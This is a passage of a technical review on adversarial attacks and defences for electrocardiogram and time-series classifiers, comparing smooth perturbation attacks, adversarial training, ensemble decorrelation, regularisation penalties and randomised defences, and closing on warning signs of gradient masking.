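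Infobae's *Un modelo de IA inspirado en el desarrollo infantil* (2026) reports that training with the method took 4.62 times less computing time than adversarial training, and that Tim Kietzmann, who led the study, told reporters the image processing hardly affects training time. ap Verlag's *Kleine KI-Modelle sehen robuster* reports up to fivefold gains in robustness in some cases. Against the gradient attacks at their largest budgets, the gains were between 2.4-fold and 3.5-fold.

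## Adversarial training on long electrocardiograms

Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs. Long medical signals are a useful second case because several research groups say that adversarial training on them takes too much computation. The most detailed test of this view is a 2024 study of electrocardiogram classifiers, which compared adversarial training with two methods that run no attacks during training.

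### What the classifier receives

On an electrocardiogram, a healthy heartbeat appears as a small P wave when the upper chambers activate, a sharp QRS complex when the lower chambers activate, and a T wave when the lower chambers recover. Hospital recordings usually have 12 leads, while watches and implanted monitors often have one. The classifier takes the voltages as a list of numbers and returns a diagnosis, such as normal rhythm or atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers fire abnormally fast.

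Someone might profit from altering an electrocardiogram. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) describes how malware could change a signal on its way to the classifier to trigger a diagnosis that pays better. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) adds biased clinical trials and attacks on pacemakers. An attack that hides atrial fibrillation could also leave a patient at greater risk of a stroke. These attacks require direct access to the data, which Han's team thought unlikely in practice, according to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020).

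Wiedeman and Wang also consider a network's vulnerability to small input changes a concern when there is no attacker. A vulnerable network probably relies on fragile patterns in its training data, and a change in recording conditions could disturb those patterns too.

### Smooth adversarial perturbations

Ordinary PGD attacks are easy to spot on an electrocardiogram because the perturbation often jumps from one limit of its allowed range to the other between neighbouring samples. These jumps add square waves that no heart produces. In a photograph, they look like faint noise.

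Han and colleagues therefore developed smooth adversarial perturbations (SAP). The attack optimises a list of values θ, but smooths it before adding it to the signal:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\theta \circledast K(s_i,\sigma_i).$$

The symbol ⊛ stands for convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights K follow a Gaussian curve with standard deviation σᵢ, cut off to a width of sᵢ samples. The five widths are 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19, with standard deviations of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. Each gradient step passes through the smoothing, so the attack is optimised to find changes that still do harm once smoothed. Han and colleagues started θ from a 20-step PGD attack and then took 40 more steps, with ε = 10 on the scale of their signals.

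The narrowest kernel turns a jump from −10 to 10 between two samples into the sequence −10, −8.9, −4.0, 4.0, 8.9, 10. The widest kernel averages over 63 milliseconds of a signal sampled 300 times per second. Each kernel's weights add up to 1, so the smoothed change never exceeds ε. SAP therefore searches a subset of the changes available to PGD, and a network that resisted every change within ε would also resist SAP.

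*Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (*Nature Medicine*, 2020) reports attacks on a 13-layer convolutional network that classified 88% of single-lead recordings correctly. SAP changed the diagnosis for 74% of the recordings the network had classified correctly. Two specialists compared 250 attacked recordings with the originals and judged that, on average, 246.5 pairs still belonged to the same class. When asked which recording in a pair had been attacked, they were right 95% of the time for PGD and 62% for SAP, compared with 50% for guessing.

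Signals close to these adversarial examples often fool the network too. For 87.6% of the recordings on which SAP had succeeded, Han and colleagues could add random noise to the attacked signal, smooth it again and still fool the network. *ECGadv* (2019) instead included smoothness in the attack's objective, and made the network give a chosen wrong diagnosis in almost every attempt.

### Three networks with different weaknesses

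Wiedeman and Wang used two public datasets, from the 2017 PhysioNet challenge and the 2018 China Physiological Signal Challenge (CPSC). They padded short recordings with zeros and cut long ones to a common length.

| | PhysioNet 2017 | CPSC 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Leads | 1 | 12 |
| Length | 60 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Samples per second | 300 | 500 |
| Values per recording (d) | 18,000 | 288,000 |
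| Diagnoses | 4 | 9 |
| Budget in adversarial training | 10 | 0.025 |
| Ordinary training per network | 352 minutes | 358 minutes |

The budgets are on different scales, because only the CPSC signals run from −1 to 1.

For each dataset, Wiedeman and Wang trained ensembles of three networks, based on the design that Han and colleagues had attacked, and averaged the three outputs. Networks that learn the same task independently tend to share weaknesses, so an attack on one often fools the others. They tried to prevent this with two methods, feature decorrelation and Fourier partitioning.

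Feature decorrelation penalises a new network for learning the same features as the earlier ones. For each batch, the program takes the 64 values that each network computes just before its final layer, and uses linear regression to predict one network's values from another's. Apart from small constants that keep the logarithms finite, the penalty is

$$\mathcal L_R=\log SS_{\text{total}}-\log SS_{\text{res}},$$

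where SS_total is the total variation in the features and SS_res is the part that the regression fails to predict. If the regression explains three quarters of the variation, the penalty is log 4, or 1.39. If it explains a fifth, the penalty is 0.22.

A regression with 64 features and a constant can fit a batch of 64 recordings perfectly even if the networks have nothing in common. Wiedeman and Wang therefore compress the features into 32 random combinations, which they redraw for each batch. They train the networks one after another and save the features of each finished network, so the penalty requires no extra passes through earlier networks. The penalty added about ten minutes per network.

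In Fourier partitioning, the first network receives the whole signal. Two filters split the signal by frequency into parts that add up to the original, and the other two networks receive one part each. A change confined to one part cannot affect the network that receives the other. The filtering had no noticeable effect on training time.

How much this helps may depend on where the filters divide the signal. Tiwari, in *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, found that changes between 0 and 5 Hz did the most damage on another electrocardiogram dataset. An attacker could concentrate on that narrow band, and partitioning would help little if two of the networks relied on that band.

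For comparison, Wiedeman and Wang also adapted *DVERGE* (2020), which diversifies an ensemble by running attacks. It alters an example, within a budget, until one network's internal features resemble those of a second example, and then trains the other networks to give the altered example its original label. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) gives the loss for network i as a sum over the other networks j:

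$$\sum_{j\neq i}\ell_{\text{CE}}\big(h^i(\tilde x_j),\,y_s\big),$$

where ℓ_CE is the usual classification loss, x̃ⱼ is the example altered against network j, and y_s is its original label. On the PhysioNet data this lowered clean accuracy until Wiedeman and Wang required the two examples to come from different classes. About 60% of those recordings are normal, so two randomly chosen recordings share a class 44% of the time.

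Each network in the adversarially trained ensemble was trained normally, then for two more hours on PGD examples. DVERGE also received six extra hours of training per ensemble.

### Measuring disagreement

The ensembles were also meant to recognise when they might be wrong, so that a clinician could check those recordings. The uncertainty score is

$$I=H\Big(\frac13\sum_k f_k(x)\Big)-\frac13\sum_k H\big(f_k(x)\big),$$

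where f_k(x) is the list of class probabilities from network k, and H is entropy, which is zero for a completely confident prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely.

The score measures how much the networks disagree, so doubt that they all share does not raise it. For example, if there are two classes and all three networks give each a probability of 50%, both terms are 0.69 and the score is zero. If two networks give the first class 99% and the third gives it 1%, the first term is 0.64, the second is 0.06, and the score is 0.58. An attack that makes all three networks give the same wrong answer also leaves the score near zero, so the networks need different weaknesses.

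Wiedeman and Wang rescale the score using the lowest and highest values from training, and count a recording as uncertain if its rescaled score is above a chosen threshold. Their main measure, uncertainty accuracy, is the share of predictions that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1.

### Accuracy and uncertainty under attack

The first table shows accuracy on clean recordings and under PGD.

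| Training | PhysioNet: clean | ε = 10 | ε = 50 | CPSC: clean | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.82% | 66.82% | 2.81% | 80.28% | 33.02% | 13.46% |
| Decorrelation | 84.41% | 68.23% | 15.12% | 79.66% | 28.79% | 13.30% |
| Partitioning | 86.75% | 58.97% | 2.58% | 79.81% | 23.00% | 2.03% |
| Decorrelation and partitioning | 85.58% | 58.97% | 5.63% | 80.28% | 24.41% | 8.76% |
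| DVERGE | 84.17% | 61.43% | 3.05% | 77.93% | 38.34% | 17.68% |
| Adversarial | 83.35% | 78.55% | 53.34% | 58.37% | 40.38% | 21.75% |
| Decorrelation and adversarial | 80.07% | 76.79% | 58.62% | 58.06% | 45.85% | 33.96% |

On the 60-second single-lead recordings, two hours of adversarial training per network raised accuracy at ε = 50 from 2.81% to 53.34% and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. It protected at least as well against smooth attacks, with 59.20% accuracy at the same ε. On the 12-lead recordings, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 22 points and raised accuracy at ε = 0.05 by only eight points. Combining decorrelation with partitioning preserved clean accuracy on these recordings, but made the ensemble less accurate under attack than ordinary training did.

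Decorrelation and partitioning did better on uncertainty accuracy, again under PGD:

| Training | PhysioNet: clean | ε = 50 | CPSC: clean | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.65% | 17.49% | 77.91% | 32.81% | 44.65% |
| Decorrelation and partitioning | 81.07% | 67.72% | 71.54% | 61.77% | 76.09% |
| Adversarial | 78.04% | 57.19% | 51.38% | 59.98% | 74.24% |

The combination scores about two points higher than adversarial training on attacked CPSC recordings, too small a difference to mean much with a test set of this size. Its advantage is clearer on clean recordings, where it scores 20 points higher.

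Uncertainty accuracy can also be high when most predictions are wrong. At ε = 0.15, the ordinary ensemble and the ensemble with decorrelation and partitioning misclassified every CPSC recording, so each one's score is the average share of recordings it flagged as uncertain. An ensemble that flagged every recording would score 100%. The ordinary ensemble's score even rises between ε = 0.05 and 0.15, as it loses its last correct predictions.

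To better estimate how useful the score would be, Wiedeman and Wang simulated a clinic. They attacked half of the recordings, mostly at the smaller budgets, and ranked all of them by uncertainty. The ensemble classified the recordings with the lowest uncertainty, and Wiedeman and Wang assumed that clinicians diagnosed the rest correctly. On CPSC data, decorrelation with partitioning led to the fewest errors overall. When no recordings were attacked, it did slightly worse than the ordinary ensemble, and the adversarially trained ensembles did much worse.

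These results may overstate how well the ensembles resist attack. The attacks took 20 steps and switched networks at each step, so they used only six or seven gradients from each network. Han and colleagues used 60 steps against a single network. The weaker attack may partly explain why an ordinary ensemble kept 68.93% accuracy under SAP at ε = 10, the budget at which SAP had changed 74% of a single network's correct diagnoses.

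The attacks also maximised the classification loss without accounting for the uncertainty score. An attacker who knew about the score could try to push all three networks toward the same wrong diagnosis, which would lower their disagreement. Tests of detectors usually include attacks designed to evade them. Without one, the uncertainty results show only how the ensembles respond to an attacker who isn't trying to avoid a clinician's review.

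The CPSC results probably contain a copying error too. The adversarially trained ensemble is the only one whose PGD and SAP figures are identical on all four measures at all four attack strengths. One set of figures may therefore be missing, and it isn't clear which attack the 21.75% belongs to.

### Does a larger input make adversarial training infeasible?

Wiedeman and Wang conclude from the CPSC results that adversarial training becomes less feasible as input dimension increases, because robust decision boundaries then require much larger networks and more training. Theoretical work on input dimension gives some reasons to expect this, but their experiment is weak evidence for it.

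Judging from the training times, an ordinary update took about 1.36 times as long per recording on CPSC as on PhysioNet, although each CPSC recording has 16 times as many values. This estimate uses 8,528 recordings for PhysioNet and about 6,400 for CPSC. The CPSC figure is inferred from the accuracies, which are all multiples of 1/639 and so imply a test set of 639 recordings, a tenth of the data. The number of time samples accounts for nearly all of the increase, since it rises from 18,000 to 24,000, a factor of 1.33. The 11 additional leads add little work because only the first layer of a convolutional network reads the leads separately. The input dimension d is therefore a poor guide to training time for these signals.

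Two hours may also have been too short. An ordinary epoch took about 4.5 minutes on CPSC. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports that an epoch of 20-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 took 6.4 times as long as an ordinary one, although it requires 21 times as many passes. If Wiedeman and Wang also used 20 steps in training, two hours allowed between one and four epochs, or at most a few hundred weight updates. *Ignition Phase* also starts with ordinary training, but only for the first 10 to 30 of 100 epochs, and the rest are adversarial.

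By the same two factors, adversarial training for all 80 epochs would have taken between 38 and 125 hours per CPSC network on the study's two graphics cards. That is a long time for an ensemble of three, but probably manageable for a group that could spend 18 hours on ordinary training. Nobody measured how many of those epochs the network would need before its robustness stopped improving, so the study gives no training time for reaching that point.

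Short training can't be the whole explanation, because it worked well on PhysioNet. The perturbation budgets used in training also differed in strength. At ε = 10, PGD lowered the ordinary PhysioNet ensemble's accuracy by 17 points, while at ε = 0.025 it lowered the CPSC ensemble's by 47 points. A network that trains against a more damaging attack usually loses more clean accuracy. The larger input may have made the CPSC attack so damaging, but the choice of ε or the nine diagnoses could also be responsible.

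Signal length is an unlikely cause, since the PhysioNet recordings lasted longer than the CPSC ones. Padding also complicates the comparison. A six-second CPSC recording padded to 48 seconds is seven-eighths zeros, so its 288,000 values overstate how much signal it contains. If the attack could also alter the padding, part of the measured vulnerability came from changes outside the recorded heartbeat.

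Other work shows that having 12 leads does not in itself prevent adversarial training from working. In *CPR*, Jia and Liao (2025) used adversarial training with SAP on PTB-XL, a collection of ten-second, 12-lead recordings. On clean recordings, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed diagnoses and false alarms, was 0.795 after adversarial training and 0.796 after ordinary training. Under SAP, the scores were 0.712 and 0.532, respectively. Jia and Liao call the computational burden of adversarial training prohibitive, but report no training times. The preprint is brief and gives the wrong title for the paper that introduced SAP, so its figures need confirmation. The network was also tested with the same kind of attack used to train it.

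### Training on shorter recordings

Recent studies have mostly avoided long inputs. Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, trained on 124,265 twelve-lead recordings from a children's hospital, each cut to about eight seconds, or 24,576 values. To improve accuracy for hospitals with little data, they used attacks to create realistic variations of the recordings.

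The method attacks only the 30% of recordings on which the network is least certain, for 20 steps each. This takes about a third as many passes through the network as attacking every recording, including the extra forward pass that ranks them. The true saving in computation is smaller, because the attack changes a compressed description of the signal, as in the planning experiments with world models, and every step must also pass through the decoder that turns the description back into a signal.

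Hospitals could also fine-tune a public, adversarially trained network instead of each training one from scratch. Eriksson, Schön and Ribeiro, in *Transferability and Adversarial Training in Automatic Classification of the Electrocardiogram*, trained networks on PTB-XL and fine-tuned them on recordings from another collection. The adversarially trained network detected atrial fibrillation better than the ordinary one, with an average precision of about 0.73 compared with 0.69, and needed roughly a quarter of the data to reach similar performance. The comparison measured accuracy on the new recordings, but not whether the network remained robust after fine-tuning.

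### How to isolate signal length

No published study appears to have varied the length of electrocardiograms while holding everything else fixed. Such an experiment could start from one set of 12-lead recordings that all last at least 48 seconds, so none needs padding. It should include only diagnoses visible throughout a recording, such as sustained atrial fibrillation or a bundle branch block, because a shorter excerpt could omit a single premature beat, which would make the label wrong.

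The researchers would then change one property at a time:

| Comparison | Duration | Samples per second | Leads | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 6, 12, 24 and 48 seconds | 500 | 12 | 36,000 to 288,000 |
| Sampling rate | 48 seconds | 125, 250 and 500 | 12 | 72,000 to 288,000 |
| Leads | 48 seconds | 500 | 1, 3 and 12 | 24,000 to 288,000 |

A longer excerpt contains more heartbeats, while a higher sampling rate mostly describes the same heartbeats in more detail. If robustness became harder to achieve with a higher sampling rate but not with a longer excerpt, the likely cause would be that the attacker has more values to change. The smoothing kernels should cover the same number of milliseconds at every sampling rate, or SAP would allow sharper changes in recordings with higher rates.

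Every network would train on the same patients, with the same diagnoses and the same ε per value, until its accuracy under attack stopped improving. A second set of runs could shrink ε in proportion to 1/√d, to separate the effect of a larger total perturbation from the other effects of length. Both sets would need several random starts, and a range of network sizes because Wiedeman and Wang's argument is partly about capacity.

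The main result would be the total computation needed to reach a given robust accuracy at each length. If it grew in proportion to the number of samples, longer recordings would add computation to adversarial training only in the way they add it to ordinary training. Faster growth would support Wiedeman and Wang's claim, as would a robust accuracy that no amount of training could reach at 48 seconds.

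## Other defences tested on medical signals

Besides ensembles, researchers have tried sensitivity penalties, distillation, new kinds of layers and random changes to the input as defences for electrocardiograms and other signals. Several papers present their method as a way to avoid the computation of adversarial training, but some of these methods still run attacks during training, and few studies report training time.

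### The noise-to-signal penalty

Ma and Liang (2020), in *Improve Robustness of DNN for ECG Signal Classification*, penalise the amount by which a perturbation can change the network's output, relative to the size of that output. A ReLU network is linear in pieces, so near an input x its output for the correct class y is

$$z_y = w_y\cdot x + b_y ,$$

where w_y is the gradient of that output with respect to the input. A perturbation δ too small to switch any ReLU on or off changes the output by w_y·δ. Within an ℓ∞ budget ε, the ratio of noise to signal is therefore at most

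$$\frac{|w_y\cdot\delta|}{|z_y|}\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\,\|w_y\|_1}{|z_y|}=R .$$

If the absolute values in w_y add up to 2 and the output is 1, a budget of 0.1 can change the output by up to 20%. The training loss combines terms that push the correct output towards 1 and the others towards 0 with a penalty, β log(1 + R), where ε is set to 1. The penalty applies only to examples that the network already classifies correctly.

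Dividing by z_y means a network can't lower R just by shrinking all its outputs, as it can with a plain gradient penalty. However, R covers only the correct class and doesn't directly limit how far a perturbation can raise the output for a wrong one.

The first tests used single heartbeats from the MIT-BIH collection, each 187 values long, about a second and a half. Ma and Liang (2020), in *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG*, then moved to the CPSC recordings that Wiedeman and Wang later used. They dropped four leads as redundant and padded the other eight to 33,792 samples each, so d = 270,336. A mask let the network ignore the padding.

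*A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Ma, 2021) compared the penalty with two alternatives on both datasets. One penalises the whole Jacobian, and the other is PGD training on an equal mix of clean and attacked examples, with 10 attack steps for heartbeats and 20 for 12-lead recordings. The table shows the convolutional networks' accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack and their training time on a V100 GPU.

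| Training | Heartbeats: clean | ε = 0.1 | Hours | 12-lead: clean | ε = 0.01 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.83% | 0.00% | 1.3 | 79.56% | 0.44% | 2 |
| Noise-to-signal penalty | 93.33% | 72.36% | 8.9 | 83.33% | 67.33% | 12 |
| Jacobian penalty | 88.53% | 50.11% | 8.6 | 82.22% | 67.33% | 24 |
| PGD | 91.17% | 64.74% | 9.2 | 82.67% | 63.56% | 12 |

The noise-to-signal penalty saved no training time on the long recordings. Ma chose the number of PGD steps partly to keep the methods' training times similar, and PGD training with fewer steps would have been faster. The Jacobian penalty took twice as long on the 12-lead data, probably because it needs derivatives for all nine classes.

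The noise-to-signal penalty did better than PGD training on heartbeats. On the 12-lead data, it classified only 17 more of the 450 test recordings correctly, too small a difference to show which method is better. Its advantage was clearer under random noise, which is closer to what recording equipment produces. With uniform noise of up to 0.3 on the 12-lead data, the network trained with the penalty had 78.22% accuracy, compared with 70.00% for the PGD-trained network and 56.67% for the ordinary one.

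Tuning adds to the computation, because a hospital would have to train several networks to find a good one. On the 12-lead data, networks with β = 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 had clean validation accuracies of 73%, 93% and 67%. The validation set had only 45 recordings, so some of this variation may be chance, but differences this large suggest that training was also unstable.

These results also weaken the case that long recordings make adversarial training infeasible. Wiedeman and Wang's adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CPSC by 22 points, while Ma's raised it by three points on inputs almost as large. Ma trained for 12 hours, while Wiedeman and Wang added two hours of training. Ma also raised the budget gradually and used a smaller final budget, 0.01 compared with their 0.025. Ma's clean accuracy fell to 73.11% with a budget of 0.05 and 62.89% with 0.1, so budget size probably explains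 part of the disagreement. Ma attributes the greater difficulty of the 12-lead task to its small training set, which has 5,905 recordings compared with 87,554 labelled heartbeats, but also mentions the high input dimension.

The PGD scores may be too high. In the first heartbeat study, a fully connected network with the penalty kept about 61% accuracy under 100 PGD steps at ε = 0.1, but about 51% under an attack that estimates gradients from random samples. An attack without access to gradients should not do better than PGD, and gradient masking is a likely cause when it does. The two tests used different numbers of heartbeats, so the comparison isn't exact. The later study did not repeat the gradient-free attack.

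The adversarially trained networks have a similar problem. One fully connected network kept 57.07% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1 but only 24.47% under SAP. SAP searches a subset of the changes PGD can make, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 24.47%. PGD training is therefore a weak baseline in these experiments, and training against a better attack might have produced a stronger baseline.

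### Adversarial distillation

Shao, Geng and colleagues (2022) tested the penalty independently in *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*. They used single-lead PhysioNet recordings, cut or padded to 9,000 samples (30 seconds), and the 13-layer network that Han and colleagues had attacked.

Their own method trains two networks in turn. The first learns from an equal mix of clean recordings and recordings attacked with SAP. It then assigns each training recording a probability for every class, and the second network learns from these probabilities instead of the original labels, again with attacks. Each attack takes five PGD steps and five smoothed steps. The probabilities are meant to show the second network which diagnoses resemble each other.

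The table shows average accuracy over five runs. In the first column, the attacker built the examples against an undefended network. In the other two, the attacker used the defended network's own gradients.

| Training | SAP on undefended network | SAP on defended network | PGD on defended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.56% | 42.56% | 39.06% |
| Jacobian penalty | 76.76% | 42.23% | 38.05% |
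| Distillation without attacks | 76.84% | 50.79% | 45.77% |
| Noise-to-signal penalty | 83.59% | 73.39% | 71.02% |
| Adversarial training | 85.51% | 80.40% | 78.55% |
| Adversarial distillation | 86.31% | 82.70% | 81.15% |

The Jacobian penalty gave no protection once the attacker targeted the defended network, although it looks useful in the first column. The noise-to-signal penalty did much better but was seven points behind adversarial training. Shao and colleagues set the strength of both penalties to values from earlier work on other data, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

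Adversarial distillation gained about two points over ordinary adversarial training, but it runs the attack for 100 epochs on each of two networks, which doubles the work. Using attacks only for the second network gave 81.48% under SAP, which kept about half of the gain. Shao and colleagues report no training times and leave reducing them to future work. They decided against free adversarial training because SAP's intermediate perturbations are less smooth than its final ones, but they did not test whether this matters.

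All of these accuracies may be somewhat inflated. Shao and colleagues balanced the classes by copying recordings from the two rarest classes before they set aside the test data, so copies of one recording could end up in both the training and test sets. They also report that accuracy under PGD stopped falling as they raised the budget to 25. The attack took 20 steps of size 1, so it could not have used a budget above 20, and the levelling off is weak evidence of robustness.

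### Distance neurons and channel suppression

Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, changed the network's design. Their classifier ends in layers of ℓ∞-distance neurons. Each neuron stores a vector w and outputs the largest difference between w and its input:

$$u(x)=\|x-w\|_\infty+b .$$

For x = (0.2, 0.9), w = (0.5, 0.1) and b = 0, the differences are 0.3 and 0.8, so the output is 0.8. If every input value changes by at most 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.1, so these layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. But they receive features from ordinary convolutional layers, which can amplify a small change to the signal first. The design therefore provides no useful certificate for the whole network.

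The second part of the design, channel suppression, acts on those features. A channel is the output of one filter along the signal. Chen and colleagues found that attacked recordings strongly activate channels that clean ones rarely activate. A small extra classifier learns how much each channel matters for each diagnosis, and the network multiplies the channels by these weights. During training the network uses the weights for the true diagnosis, and afterwards it uses those for the diagnosis the extra classifier predicts.

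The network still depends on adversarial training, with ten PGD steps per update. Without it, a score that combines clean accuracy with average accuracy under PGD fell from 91.03% to 53.04% on MIT-BIH heartbeats, and from 83.01% to 46.76% on CPSC recordings. Chen and colleagues do not report training time, but they list long computation as one of the method's problems.

The next table shows accuracy at ε = 0.1 for heartbeats and 0.01 for CPSC. MI-FGSM repeats FGSM steps with momentum. C&W searches for the smallest change that fools the network, so it has no fixed ε here.

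| Attack | Heartbeats | CPSC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.44% | 84.89% |
| FGSM | 89.56% | 86.67% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 85.26% | 84.89% |
| MI-FGSM, 100 steps | 88.43% | 61.33% |
| C&W, 100 steps | 86.25% | 60.89% |

On CPSC, PGD did not lower accuracy at ε = 0.01 and left it at 74.67% at ε = 0.1, but MI-FGSM lowered it to 61.33% at ε = 0.01. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples that MI-FGSM found, which is a strong sign of gradient masking. The paper's claimed lead of more than 30 points over earlier methods on CPSC depends on those PGD scores. At ε = 0.01, the network's accuracy under MI-FGSM is no higher than that of Ma's PGD-trained network under PGD.

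The heartbeat results are more credible, since PGD was the strongest attack there and the network scored 13 points higher than the one with the noise-to-signal penalty. However, the study doesn't test an attack designed for this network, which would also be designed to make the extra classifier produce the wrong channel weights.

### Random changes to the signal

*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) uses no attacks in training. The data come from the UCR archive, which holds 128 collections of short time series from medicine and many other fields. A layer in front of the classifier alters each series in one of five ways: it adds uniform noise to randomly chosen values, sets random values to zero, blanks out short segments, adds Gaussian noise, or smooths the series.

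The slowest of the five methods increased training time by 14.07%. But Han reports only clean accuracy for the individual methods, and all five lowered it, from 82.3% to between 75.2% and 81.3% with the InceptionTime network. The method that competes with PGD training is an ensemble that averages the outputs of six networks, one for each alteration and one without any. The ensemble took 141 hours to train, compared with 22 for one ordinary network and 479 for PGD training with 40 steps. Each prediction also requires running six networks instead of one.

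When attacks could change each value by up to 0.1, the InceptionTime ensemble scored higher than PGD training against five of six attacks. Against the PGD attack, the ensemble scored 55.9% and PGD training scored 53.8%. The exception was BIM, a close relative of PGD, against which PGD training scored 57.7% and the ensemble 54.3%. On a smaller set of tasks with an 18-layer residual network, the ensemble scored higher against all six attacks.

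Much of this advantage comes from better clean accuracy, which averaging several networks often improves. Clean accuracy was 83.9% for the InceptionTime ensemble and 80.7% for PGD training, and each kept two thirds of that accuracy under PGD attack. A fairer comparison would include an ensemble of six ordinary networks, to measure what the alterations add, and an ensemble of networks trained with single-step attacks.

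Han describes the six attacks in their standard forms, with no adaptation to the defence. The theoretical argument is that random alterations keep the attacker's gradient from matching the most harmful change. But an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, as attacks on diffusion purifiers do, and recover a useful direction. Without a test against this kind of attack, the robust accuracies are upper limits, and a stronger attack might reduce accuracy considerably.

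### Perturbing an encoded recording

In the children's hospital study, Yang and colleagues attacked a compressed version of each recording. They turned every lead into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time, and compressed the spectrograms with an autoencoder that was first trained on photographs and then adapted to spectrograms. Because the decoder, which rebuilds the spectrograms, was trained on real recordings, it should produce plausible heartbeats rather than the square waves that ordinary PGD produces.

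Yang and colleagues trained networks to detect a weakly pumping left ventricle, using a random 10% of their recordings to imitate a hospital with little data. They report competitive performance in some groups of patients, including those with pacemakers. Their metrics compare how well networks rank patients by risk, which is evidence about accuracy but not about resistance to an attacker.

The training attack was also mild. Its 20 steps of 0.001 could change each encoded value by at most 0.02, far below the stated limit of 0.5. Larger perturbations might produce a more robust network, or might make the decoder produce implausible signals.

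### What counts as a small change

All of these attacks need a definition of a small change, and an ℓp budget is a poor one for heartbeats. Ma judged perturbations on CPSC recordings to be noticeable above 0.01, but heartbeats became hard to recognise only above 0.1. The same budget also corresponds to different voltages in different recordings, because Ma scaled each CPSC lead by its own largest value. A budget of 0.01 is 20 microvolts in a lead that peaks at 2 millivolts, and 5 microvolts in one that peaks at 0.5 millivolts.

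An ℓ∞ budget can be too large. In a lead that peaks at 1 millivolt, ε = 0.1 can erase a P wave 0.1 millivolts tall. Missing P waves are a sign of atrial fibrillation, so a changed diagnosis might be correct.

The same budget can also exclude harmless changes. If the steep rise of a heartbeat takes 40 milliseconds (20 samples at 500 per second), shifting the recording by one sample changes values on that slope by about 0.05. That is five times the CPSC budget, although no doctor would read the shifted recording differently.

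The Wasserstein distance reflects the size of such shifts better than the ℓ∞ distance. It treats a signal as a pile of material and measures how much of it has to move and how far. If a spike of height 1 moves by one sample, both distances are 1, but if it moves by a hundred samples, the Wasserstein distance is 100 and the ℓ∞ distance is still 1. The standard Wasserstein distance needs non-negative values, so an electrocardiogram has to be transformed first. A Wasserstein budget would also probably make adversarial training slower, because a PGD attack would have to solve an optimisation problem after every step to bring the perturbation back within the budget, whereas an ℓ∞ attack only clips each value.

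Smoothness is easier to enforce, as SAP does with a few convolutions per step. Requiring it excludes perturbations that look artificial, but also some that occur in practice. Yang and colleagues imitated real interference by giving one of their comparison networks noise at up to 150 hertz, including the ranges typical of muscle activity and moving electrodes. A network trained only on smooth changes might not learn to ignore such noise.

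Yang and colleagues also use cosine similarity to keep an attacked signal close to the original. This measure ignores overall amplitude, so doubling every voltage leaves it at 1, but amplitude helps doctors recognise a thickened heart muscle. No single distance seems to match clinical judgement, so researchers should at least test a defence against several kinds of perturbation and have specialists check that the diagnosis hasn't changed.

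### How long the tested signals are

Most of these experiments used short inputs:

| Data | Values per input | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH heartbeats | 187 | 1.5 seconds |
| UCR series | Under 3,000 | Varies |
| PhysioNet 2017, as cut by Shao and colleagues | 9,000 | 30 seconds |
| Children's recordings | 24,576 | 8 seconds |
| CPSC, eight leads | 270,336 | 68 seconds, with padding |

Only the CPSC inputs have more values than a 224×224 colour photograph, and many of them are mostly padding. Portable monitors often record for a whole day. At 125 samples per second, that produces 10.8 million values per lead, 40 times as many as the largest input in the table.

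## Do the cheaper methods hold up against stronger attacks?

Most of the faster methods weaken the search for adversarial examples during training or drop it. The main disagreement is whether a network trained without strong attacks can withstand them in testing. Many defences with impressive first results later failed against stronger attacks. Their first results were usually misleading because the attacks relied on gradients that did not help find adversarial examples.

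### Gradient masking and its warning signs

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking, in which misleading gradients keep the attack from finding adversarial examples. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, and their claims held up.

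The gradient can fail in three ways, and each has a remedy:

- Rounding and similar operations have a derivative of zero almost everywhere. BPDA gets around this with a smooth substitute in the backward pass, as in the attacks on diffusion purifiers.
- Random changes to the input or the network make each gradient unreliable. The attacker averages gradients over many random draws.
- A defence that passes its input through a very long chain of computation can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient can bypass the chain.

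One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and 80% after adversarial training with seven steps of an attack adapted to the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using a smooth substitute for the encoding and lowered these figures to 0% and 30%. PGD training without the encoding kept 47%. The encoded network did worse because it had trained against a weak attack.

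They list five warning signs of gradient masking:

1. One-step attacks succeed more often than iterated ones.
2. Attacks that use no gradients succeed more often than attacks that do.
3. An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some inputs, although it could replace the whole image.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

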